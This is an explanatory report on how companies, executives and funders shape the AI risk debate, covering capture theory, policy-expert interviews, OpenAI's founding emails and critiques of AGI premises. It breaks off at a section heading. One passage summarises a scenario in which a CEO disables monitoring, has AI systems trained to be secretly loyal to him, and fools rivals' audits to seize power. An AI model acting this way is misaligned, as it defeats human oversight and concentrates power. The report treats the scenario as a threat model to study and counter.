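# Narrative capture: how companies, executives and funders influence the debate on AI risk

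## What narrative capture means and how it can be recognised

Narrative capture occurs when actors who gain from a particular account of an issue lead a group to accept it beyond what the evidence supports. The group may be a profession, a research community, a parliament or the general public. In the debate over the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), some critics say that AI companies talk up the danger of human extinction to make their products seem powerful and attract investment, or to bring about rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Others say that companies and their investors play the danger down to avoid regulation. Donors who fund research on catastrophic risk are also accused of capture. The accusers often have a stake in the debate themselves. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) questions the sincerity of some complaints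 about capture, particularly those that companies make when it suits them.

### The vocabulary of the debate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people at most intellectual work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, for instance under a tyranny that nobody could overthrow. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models.

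The AI safety community consists of the researchers, organisations and donors who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Many of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. The glossary in AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticises effective altruists for a "narrow view of human reason" drawn from decision theory and economics. The community also overlaps with the industry it worries about. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of how the community recruits and what it counts as knowledge, places its members in technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

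Framing means describing an issue in a way that emphasises some causes, dangers and remedies over others. A senator who asks how to keep AI under human control frames it as a hazard, while one who asks how to stay ahead of China frames it as an asset. Agenda-setting means influencing which questions people discuss. If a committee spends its year on chatbots and never discusses police surveillance, whoever chose the topics has shaped the outcome without having to win an argument.

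Scholars of science and technology use a broader term, sociotechnical imaginaries, for the pictures of the future behind such choices. Sheila Jasanoff defines them as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people believe science and technology can bring about. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) applies the idea to AI risk by comparing three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established organisation concerned with extinction, expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity and wants international limits and an "off switch". The investor Marc Andreessen expects technology to solve every material problem and treats regulation as the enemy. The Distributed AI Research Institute starts from the harm that AI does now to marginalised people, and argues that they have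 the right to refuse a harmful system even when engineers could build it.

Each camp's picture of the future largely determines the remedy it proposes, so control over that picture is valuable. Oldenburg and Papyshev also argue that all three camps treat AI's path as predetermined. That fits less well with their own reading, in which one institute calls for a halt and another says that communities can reject the technology. They chose only one text for each camp, so their comparison helps explain the logic of the manifestos but is a poor guide to what most people in each camp think.

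### From captured regulators to captured beliefs

An imaginary can be widely shared without anyone having captured it. The theory of how an interested party captures an institution began with regulators. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that an industry as a rule acquires the regulation it lives under, and that the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and price-fixing. Established firms usually gain more from barriers to entry than from cash, because cash would attract new firms to share it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board was created in 1938. Texas and Louisiana limited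 a truck's payload to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

Voters tolerate such rules because each loses a little and barely notices, while a few producers gain a lot and can organise. Stigler took this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, according to an essay in ProMarket (2021). He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but his argument is what most people still mean by it. It underlies the suspicion that a large AI company asks for licences to keep small rivals out. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator on other grounds, argues against that suspicion that technology firms have seldom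 lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies whose work AI threatens could try to sway a regulator too.

Stigler's "as a rule" was too strong, as a critic in ProMarket complained, and his method of proof was weaker still. He told researchers to infer a law's true purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject that inference because every regulation moves money around, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. As a cautionary case, they cite an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to become US attorney general, advised a railway president to leave the Interstate Commerce Commission alone because it would come round to the railways' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only that one man with a stake in the outcome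 predicted capture. Researchers could easily make the same mistake with quotable emails from AI executives.

Wei and colleagues draw on this later work to define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Both conditions must hold, so a bad law that no company asked for does not qualify, and neither does a good law that companies lobbied for. The definition covers rules that are too weak as well as rules that shut out rivals. Carpenter and Moss add that capture comes in degrees. Where it is strong, the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new regime, and where it is weak, the regulation still does some good, though less than it should. Conditions in AI seem to favour capture, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points to the speed of innovation, the gap between what companies and officials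 know, and the concentration of resources in a few firms.

Stigler's account does not easily explain why regulators would favour an industry out of sincere belief. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, American bank regulators repeatedly sided with the banks, and many of them seem to have believed that deregulation was good for the country. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the legal scholar James Kwak (2014) attributes this to cultural capture, which is influence that works through shared identity, status and personal ties instead of payments or threats.

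Identity matters because people trust members of their own group more, even when an experimenter has assigned the groups at random. Kwak describes a 2010 visit by staff of the new consumer protection bureau to a large financial institution. An executive introduced himself to an employee of the agency that regulated the bank, thinking this person was one of the visitors. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

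People defer to status even when they have no good reason to. In one experiment, the experimenters labelled some players stars, supposedly for their scores on a trivia quiz but actually at random, and participants offered those players more money. Bankers had wealth, glamour and the support of Nobel laureates. A regulator who could not follow the mathematics of a risk model could still see which famous economists endorsed it.

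Relationships matter because it is harder to act against someone you meet often. Kwak quotes a blogger, Steve Randy Waldman, who attended a friendly meeting at the US Treasury where the only material benefit on offer was cookies. Waldman left more sympathetic to the officials and concluded that they had corrupted him a little.

Such influence is very hard to prove, because a belief nearly always has several possible causes and the beliefs that spread in this way tend to have respectable arguments behind them. Kwak acknowledges this, and also that much of the deregulation he dislikes was within the range of reasonable disagreement at the time. But he expects cultural capture to matter most where an issue is complicated and officials lack the means to judge it for themselves, since people then rely on those they trust. AI risk fits that description well. The central claims concern systems that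 do not yet exist, and many of the people best placed to judge those claims work for companies that hope to build such systems.

Kwak's mechanisms can also apply to people outside public office. Researchers, journalists and donors have groups they belong to, people they look up to and friends they would rather not offend. Kwak mentions "deep capture", an idea that two other legal scholars, Jon Hanson and David Yosifon, apply to society as a whole. *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories*, an opinion essay in Oxford Political Review, makes a similar argument about AI. It says companies have "narrative power", meaning that they use storytelling and their influence to make certain ways of talking seem natural and to steer research. Its evidence is mostly about access. At a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023, 13 of the 22 reported guests were technology chief executives. A White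 House round table a year later included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia, but nobody from universities or civil society. These guest lists show that executives had a chance to speak, but not that anyone in the room changed their mind.

A critic can hold a regulator's legal duty and record of decisions against the public interest. When the idea of capture is applied to communities and publics, the critic has only their beliefs to assess, and the natural standard for a belief is the evidence. Groups other than companies can also benefit from capture. Carpenter and Moss allow that unions or activists may capture a regulator, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that some people in AI safety now sponsor social media posts and work with influencers to spread their warnings.

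### What policy experts reported in 2024

Wei and colleagues give the most detailed account of the channels through which AI companies influence policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, leaders of US think tanks and the staff of a foundation. Four of the interviews were with people at European organisations. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible mechanisms and asked which mattered most for AI.

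The researchers call a channel direct if it acts on policymakers and indirect if it acts on people who influence them, such as academics, journalists, auditors or the public.

| Channel | Type | How it works | Interviews naming it, of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Direct | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Direct | Private meetings, dinners, briefings, trade associations | 13 |
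| Academic capture | Indirect | Funding laboratories, sharing computing power, promoting sympathetic scholars | 10 |
| Information management | Direct | Holding back awkward facts and publicising flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Direct | Deference to technical expertise and to celebrated executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Indirect | Sponsored content, jointly hosted events, ties with journalists | 7 |
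| Donations and gifts | Direct | Campaign money, speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Direct | Slowing the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Direct | Burying officials in submissions | 1 |

The framework also covers the revolving door between government and industry, group identity, relationship networks, public relations, and influence over private auditors and standards bodies.

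The experts gave many examples of agenda-setting. Companies tell officials that regulation would lose the United States a race with China, or that safety and innovation conflict. They publish voluntary policies that then become the starting point for law. They also like to argue over technical detail, where they hold the statistics. The former congressional staffer compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own numbers. The experts also discussed status. One researcher described executives who dismiss outside experts as out of date and present "the builders" as the people who know there is nothing to fear.

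The same former staffer said that a company need not pay academics to change their views, because it can find and support those who already hold views that suit it. This shifts the balance of the debate even if every scholar involved is sincere. An AI ethics researcher recalled asking a group of critics of corporate influence at an academic conference how many of them had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had.

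The experts gave little support to Stigler's classic account as a description of AI. Most feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One thought developers had not yet made enough commercial progress to care, which was truer in early 2024 than it is now. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

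Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, although many disliked how much influence companies had. Wei and colleagues also warn against concluding from their work that capture has happened. Capture is hard to establish partly because nobody can say that an outcome goes against the public interest without some agreement on what that interest is. The experts named 14 different goals for regulation. Prevention of harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven.

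The counts need careful interpretation. Wei and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the companies' view is missing. Because the experts were given a list of mechanisms, the counts measure how many experts found each one important, and a channel with 15 mentions could still influence policy less than one with four. They also reflect a time when none of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union was enforcing any rules for general-purpose AI. One expert who did not yet rate donations as a dominant channel expected them to appear later.

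### What an accusation has to show

Carpenter and Moss set a demanding standard for alleging regulatory capture. The accuser must give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Most of this standard can also be applied to narrative capture. The accuser must show that someone had an interest in shaping the debate and a channel for doing so, that what people say or believe changed, and that there is a gap between that belief and the evidence.

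An actor has an interest if it gains money, power, status or freedom from rules when the group accepts the claim. Interests are easy to find, since almost any claim about AI benefits someone. A channel is a way the actor could reach the group, such as a grant, a job, an invitation, a sponsored video or a seat at a hearing.

The change is harder to establish. Members of the group must say or believe something they probably would not have otherwise, or the group must have filled up with people who already believed it. Agreement with a company is not enough. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), his chapter in the same book, Carpenter complains that generations of researchers found that officials' decisions matched an industry's wishes and called it capture, when the interests of the public and the industry may have coincided. A company and an independent scientist may likewise give the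 same warning because both have looked at the same results.

Narrative capture also requires a gap between what people believe and what the evidence supports. If a company persuades people of something that the evidence supports, it has informed them, whatever it hoped to gain. This gap is usually hard to establish for AI, because there are no past superintelligences from which to estimate how often disasters occur. Critics can seldom show that a forecast of catastrophe or a reassurance is false. They can more often show that people treat an open question as closed, or that a well-documented danger has dropped out of the discussion. Beliefs must also be compared with the evidence that people had at the time. Kwak argues, in discussing the banks, that a bad outcome does not prove that a policy was unreasonable when officials chose it.

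Showing that a company, executive or funder stands to gain from a claim about AI risk, and has a way to influence the debate, establishes only a conflict of interest. That is a good reason to check the claim, but no reason to think it false. Smoke alarm makers gain when people worry about fire, but the danger of fire is still real. Motive matters to people who can't check a claim themselves, because it affects how much weight they should give to the fact that someone has issued a warning.

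An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, makes this precise. Suppose a listener gives some danger a probability of 20%. The company concerned would issue a warning with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and, because warnings bring it attention, with probability 0.6 if it is not. Imagine 100 such situations. In 20 of them the danger is real, and the company warns in 18. In the other 80 there is no danger, and the company warns in 48. A listener who hears a warning is therefore in one of 66 situations, of which 18 are dangerous:

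(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

The warning has raised the listener's estimate of the risk from 20% to 27%. The company's motive makes the warning much weaker evidence of danger, but does not make it evidence of safety.

If the warning is costly, for example because the company must withdraw a profitable product when it gives one, the company would warn less often whether or not the danger is real, say with probability 0.5 if it is and 0.05 if it is not. Of the 100 situations, 10 now have a warning and a real danger, and 4 have a warning but no danger, so the probability that the danger is real when the company warns rises to 10 in 14, or about 71%. Economists call such an act a costly signal, one that an insincere actor would be unlikely to perform because it loses money, time or power. In safety-washing, by contrast, a company uses safety research or language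 to look more careful than it is. A reader's summary of *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as "performative, low-cost nods to safety".

The same arithmetic applies to reassurance. If a company would call its product safe with probability 0.95 when it is safe and 0.8 when it is dangerous, its assurance lowers a listener's estimate of the chance that the product is dangerous only from 20% to about 17%.

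Outsiders often misjudge how much a company gives up by making a public statement. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A company gives up little when its chief executive asks a legislature for regulation if its lobbyists will fight the bill anyway, even though the request seems to offer up the company's freedom.

A costly warning is also better evidence that a company's leaders are sincere than that they are right, because leaders who sincerely but wrongly believe in a danger will give costly warnings too. If such mistaken beliefs raise the chance of a costly warning when there is no real danger from 0.05 to 0.25, the probability that the danger is real falls from 71% to 33%.

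## 2000 to 2018: why beliefs about AGI made a few executives seem decisive

The founders of today's frontier developers took many of their beliefs about AI from writers outside the industry. The oldest goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

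I. J. Good did not say who would own the machine, and that question became pressing once people set out to build one. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. At first he wanted to bring about superintelligence as fast as possible, but within a few years he expected disaster unless somebody worked out beforehand how to give it good goals.

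The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied a term for what the first builder of AGI might gain. In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), he defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A world government, a dictator or a machine could be a singleton. Bostrom did not think every singleton would be bad, since one could also end arms races.

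According to his book *Superintelligence* (2014), a company or state would need a decisive strategic advantage to get that far, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all others. Whether the frontrunner gets one depends largely on the speed of the takeoff, the passage from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of the next. If the takeoff lasts a week, the leader has a superintelligence before the next project's takeoff begins. If it lasts thirty years, the lead matters little, and several projects will go through the takeoff at the same time.

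Yudkowsky drew the harshest conclusion, that somebody has to carry out what he calls a pivotal act, because even if the first builder is careful, the second or third may not be. In the comments on Ruthenis's *Reshaping the AI Industry* (2022), John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, defines this as an act after which nobody will build an unaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Yudkowsky's best-known example, which he offers as an illustration, not a plan, is destroying all the specialised chips on which companies train AI. Another commenter guessed that a well-behaved superintelligence would watch everyone and step in when necessary. A third replied that rule by a small group of all-powerful people would be so terrible that other paths to safety were worth the gamble.

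### From the first builder to the person in charge

"AGI is near and the first builder wins" is a claim about technology. "The character of the person in charge decides the future" is a claim about a few individuals, and it takes five premises to get there:

1. Someone will build AGI soon, while the people who now run AI companies are still running them.
2. The first company to build it gains a decisive strategic advantage.
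3. The AI does what the company wants, and the company does what its head wants.
4. The heads of companies differ enough in character to use such power in different ways.
5. If this head left, the successor would act differently.

The third is easy to overlook. Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez about a future directed by "the values of one to 10 minds", by which he meant artificial minds. He said nobody can currently decide what values those minds will have, because nobody has solved the alignment problem. If that is still true when AGI arrives, the character of the person running the company might well make no difference to the result.

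A calculation with invented numbers helps explain why the conclusion appeals to people who accept the premises. Suppose the chance of AGI in the period is 0.5, the chance that one developer then gains a decisive lead is 0.5, and the chance that a particular firm is that developer is 0.3. Suppose also that the head of the firm changes the chance of a good outcome by 0.1, compared with whoever would otherwise have the job. This last number represents the third, fourth and fifth premises combined.

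| Illustrative case | AGI in the period | One firm gains a decisive lead | This firm is the one | Difference its head makes | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All premises plausible | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0075 |
| Decisive lead unlikely | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0003 |
| Head easily replaced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, one person's presence in one job changes the probability of a good future by three quarters of a percentage point. If a bad outcome means the death of everyone, that change is worth an expected 60 million lives out of the eight billion people now alive, not counting future generations. Cutting the chance of a decisive lead from 0.5 to 0.02 lowers the figure 25-fold, which still leaves 2.4 million. When all of humanity is at stake, almost any probability above zero looks like an overwhelming reason to act, and nobody has the data to say whether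 the chance of a decisive lead is closer to 0.5 or to 0.02.

The fourth factor deserves more suspicion than it gets. It is zero if the successor would do the same things, and negative if the successor would do better. Every founder is inclined to think their own figure is positive, but they cannot all be better than their rivals. The table also omits the firm's effect on everybody else. If adding a competitor makes the others hurry, and their hurrying lowers the odds of a good outcome by 1.5 percentage points if AGI arrives, the loss is 0.5 × 0.015 = 0.0075, which cancels the whole benefit in the first row.

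### DeepMind, and a rival to it

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general intelligence, at a time when most scientists avoided the phrase. Legg told the blogger Alexander Kruel in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, followed closely by an engineered pathogen. The investor Peter Thiel, who also funded Yudkowsky's institute, provided some of the company's early money. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board as part of the deal, to limit what Google could do with their technology.

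OpenAI began as a response to Google. Bostrom's book was part of the motivation, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, but the best evidence of what the founders thought is in emails released through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Both sides had reasons to be selective about what they released. OpenAI (2024) published some of the emails under the title *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, and in *The truth Elon left out* it accuses Musk of cherry-picking from co-founder Greg Brockman's private journal. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines the court's documents with the company's, but many passages are still redacted. The emails are still better evidence of what the founders believed than press releases are, because the founders were trying to persuade each other and not the public.

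On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost definitely no. In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. People have joined many races to keep somebody else from winning, but Altman did not discuss whether a new entrant would speed this one up.

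A month later, in June, Altman suggested that five people should govern the resulting technology: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Altman himself. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and the five would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Altman also advised holding back a letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all." In that exchange, neither man asked why the decision should belong to five rich men from the technology industry. Their premises implied that somebody had to make it, and they trusted themselves more than Google. The committee was never formed, and by November Altman was planning a board that would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

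The founders also discussed how to present OpenAI. Brockman told Musk in November 2015 that he hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and shift the conversation towards humanity winning instead of any one company. He thought this was the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk wanted the announcement to appeal more to the general public, so that people would root for them. He also wrote that they should announce a commitment of $1 billion instead of $100 million, "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and that he would cover whatever others did not. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, Musk gave the non-profit under $45 million and other donors gave it over $90 million.

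The message about humanity helped with recruitment. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman expected DeepMind to make large counteroffers to the new staff. He reported that the team felt great and said DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. In February 2016 OpenAI was offering new researchers a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000, and one candidate who was close to accepting earned $800,000 a year at Facebook. A researcher who takes such a cut probably means what he says about the mission. That belief also saved the company a lot of money, which is a reason to encourage it whether or not it is true.

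In January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted warned Musk that giving AI away might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, summarised the worry for his colleagues, writing that in a hard takeoff (a very sudden intelligence explosion), open research would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build an unsafe AI. He agreed that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit, and that it was fine not to share the science, although sharing it was the right strategy for the time being because it helped recruitment. Musk answered, "Yup." This exchange does not prove deception. In March, Brockman drafted an answer for a Wired fact-checker saying that the laboratory might later hold back dangerous work, but he did not mention recruitment.

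Musk wrote in a February 2016 email that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He offered no evidence in the email that Hassabis held this philosophy.

### The quarrel over control in 2017

By mid-2017 the founders had concluded that they needed far more computing power. In July, Sutskever told Musk that less than $10 billion of hardware might ultimately be enough for AGI, and that with the funding they would have a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". Musk had his own reasons for wanting a different structure. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) reports from the trial that in 2016 he had written to a colleague at another of his companies that DeepMind was moving very fast and that the non-profit form might have been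 a mistake, because it lacked urgency. The founders agreed to create a for-profit company, then spent about six weeks arguing over who would control it.

OpenAI says that Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. His own email of 13 September is only slightly milder. He would appoint four directors and the others three, and he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve. He thought the board should probably grow to sixteen if it really ended up deciding the fate of the world, which would leave him with about a quarter of the influence. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, had recorded in August that Brockman and Sutskever's one firm condition was an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI, with power spread out after the first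 two or three years.

On 20 September Sutskever sent Musk and Altman a letter from himself and Brockman with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". The two men now viewed their partners with the suspicion that all four had so far reserved for Google. They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want that, but they wrote that the negotiation had shown them how much control mattered to him, since he insisted on being chief executive even while saying he hated the job. They argued that they had all founded OpenAI to avoid an AGI dictatorship, which Musk himself feared Hassabis might create, so it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

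Brockman and Sutskever also wrote that they could not fully trust Altman's judgement, that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and that they did not know whether AGI was truly his main motive. He later got the job and kept it apart from a few days in 2023, when the board dismissed him, as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* recounts.

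More unusually, they said they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and had not pressed the question of control because their own shares seemed good enough. The two men believed this was the highest-stakes conversation of their lives, yet by their own account they had nearly given way on control, the issue they cared about most, partly because of money.

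Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay. The four disagreed about which of them could be trusted with control of OpenAI, but none questioned the premise that whoever ran it might run the world.

### Raising money on the same beliefs

On 31 January 2018, Brockman told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI could happen within ten years. He said these people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. The prospect of AGI was attracting investors well before OpenAI had a product to sell.

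"Our biggest tool is the moral high ground," Brockman wrote in the same email. To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI should try its best to remain a non-profit and put real effort into safety, since it does not matter who wins if everyone dies. It should also give governments trusted and unbiased advice, because officials mistrusted what companies told them. Sincerity and strategy are hard to separate here, and Brockman may never have separated them himself. The word "tool" will stand out to readers who already suspect the company, but he was writing privately to a man who shared his fears, and some of his recommendations would have required sacrifices, such as refusing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race.

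The forecasts behind the fundraising were too confident. In July 2017 Sutskever expected that within three years robotics would be completely solved, AI would prove a long-standing theorem and win programming competitions consistently, and there would be convincing chatbots. He expected OpenAI to solve the problem of adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool an AI, by the end of that August. Neither that problem nor robotics has been solved. Brockman thought that OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, at least in outline, by about 2021. But the founders also bet that more computing power would bring large gains, and they were right, though many experts disagreed at the time. They were overconfident mainly about timing and safety.

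In December 2018, after he had left the board, Musk told OpenAI's leaders that the company needed still more money: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." Three months later OpenAI announced a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns. OpenAI says it saw no other way to raise the capital it needed.

### Doubts about the premises

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest objection. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They argue that inventing new methods, building useful products and getting people and organisations to adopt them are separate steps, each with its own speed limits. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. On this view, no company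 wins by being the first to cross a line, so the second premise fails and the first company's chief executive does not gain the leverage it implied. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that policies meant to keep powerful AI in few hands would concentrate the power that people fear.

Believers in a fast takeoff reply that AI research can advance without anyone redesigning a factory. If AI systems do the research, a company could improve its models enormously before the outside world has adopted the previous generation. This answers only part of the objection, because a superintelligence in a data centre would still have to gain control of armies and governments, which are slow to adopt new technology.

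Other critics attack the concept of AGI itself. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call it a vague term that helps executives attract capital and avoid accountability. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft sets the threshold at $100 billion in profit. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because its promise can be used to justify any harm today. Former Google chief Eric Schmidt, for example, dismissed concerns about data centre emissions by saying that AI has the best chance of solving climate change. The institute adds that people who warn of extinction also make the technology seem all-powerful, even if they don't intend to. Heaven (2025) goes further in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory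 of our time*.

These critics are right that a term whose definitions range from "most valuable work" to a profit target lets companies claim almost anything. They are less convincing when they turn from who benefits to what AI could do. AI Now cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That finding covers only one route to AGI, and it is getting old. The institute also dismissed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as a poor proxy for what companies promise. By September 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the test, had declared its hardest tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Solving closed problems with known answers is still a long way from curing cancer, as AI Now said, but the word "shallow" is now harder to defend.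 AI Now also writes that companies constantly place AGI months or weeks away, but its own notes include Hassabis's forecast of five to ten years.

A more damaging objection to the importance of executives is that several companies may stay close together. In December 2018, Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google at "0%. Not 1%" unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. They did change, and six years later OpenAI was calling itself the leading AI research laboratory. Google's advantage had looked overwhelming to Musk, but money could overcome it. Believers in a takeoff can answer that it had not begun and that a lead matters only once it has.

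Competition also lowers the fourth number in the calculation, because a chief executive with close rivals cannot easily act very differently from them. OpenAI's founders turned Musk away partly because of the mission, then set up a for-profit arm anyway, under different leadership, because they lacked capital. This is one case, told by an interested party, but it suggests that the need for money mattered more than the character of whoever was in charge.

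### The same premises as a reason to restrain executives

If the head of an AI company might control the future, that is also a reason to limit his power. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, published by the AI Futures Project in October 2025, Alex Kastner imagines the chief executive of a fictional company, OpenBrain, who fears in 2027 that the government will push him aside. He has private access to an AI that never refuses a request and keeps no record of conversations. He uses his own permissions, and others granted by a few compliant employees, to disable the monitoring that stands in his way. Copies of the AI then train the next model to be secretly loyal to him, and that model passes the loyalty on to its successor.

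When the president sets up an oversight committee, it takes advice from the chief executive's AI. The company lobbies the government to merge all American computing power into one project, which removes its rivals. The rivals demand an audit, but the AI fools their tests. It then spreads through the economy and the army, makes the chief executive popular, and leaves the president as a figurehead.

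Members of the AI Futures Project guess that the probability of a chief executive using AI to become dictator is between 2% and 20%, provided AI does not itself take over. The group says its story assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they want, but that nobody can reliably check what its goals are. It admits that these two assumptions are in tension. The story also requires one company to have a commanding lead and a chief executive who wants power badly enough to take it. It does not cover what would happen with two or three equally capable companies, which a reader of the group's post asked about.

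A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the story doubted that subtle manipulation of the public would raise the odds of a dictatorship more than tenfold, and thought the odds were too low to begin with for that to be enough. A tenfold increase would raise odds of one in a thousand, for example, to about one in a hundred. The commenter had little confidence in this guess, and Kastner, in another copy of the post, calls his scenario one plausible story among a few.

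His group proposes remedies that do not depend on a virtuous chief executive. It says governments should require transparency early, and companies should monitor all their employees, including the chief executive, with systems that no single person fully understands. The AIs a company uses internally should follow the same published rules as the ones it sells. The group expects this to be considerably easier than preventing misaligned AI, and quotes the letter of September 2017 as evidence that OpenAI's founders saw the danger.

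Opponents of the companies often also see a few individuals as decisive. The journalist Brian Merchant, quoted in Transformer, says that people angry at the industry see "billionaire AI executives as uniquely powerful actors" who answer to almost nobody. In March 2026 protesters in San Francisco demanded that chief executives commit to a pause if everyone else did. In April someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man and reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Such an attack is a crime, and it makes sense as a way to stop AI only if the fifth premise is true. If a successor would carry on with the same investors, staff and rivals, removing a chief executive or winning him over changes little, and the important part of the protesters' demand is the condition that everyone else pause too.

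## 2015 to 2022: how funders, companies and the safety community became entangled

People who believed that a few AI developers might decide the future had a reason to get close to them. Between 2015 and 2022, donors who feared AI began paying for its development as well as for research into its dangers, and safety researchers went to work for the developers. Critics say that these ties made the safety community less skeptical of the companies. The ties are easy to document because the people involved disclosed many of them, but it is much harder to show how they affected anyone's beliefs.

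The early donors mostly supported institutes that did not build AI. Peter Thiel gave money to Yudkowsky's institute. In January 2015 Elon Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had helped set up. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that mainly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, supported Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

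### A foundation on OpenAI's board

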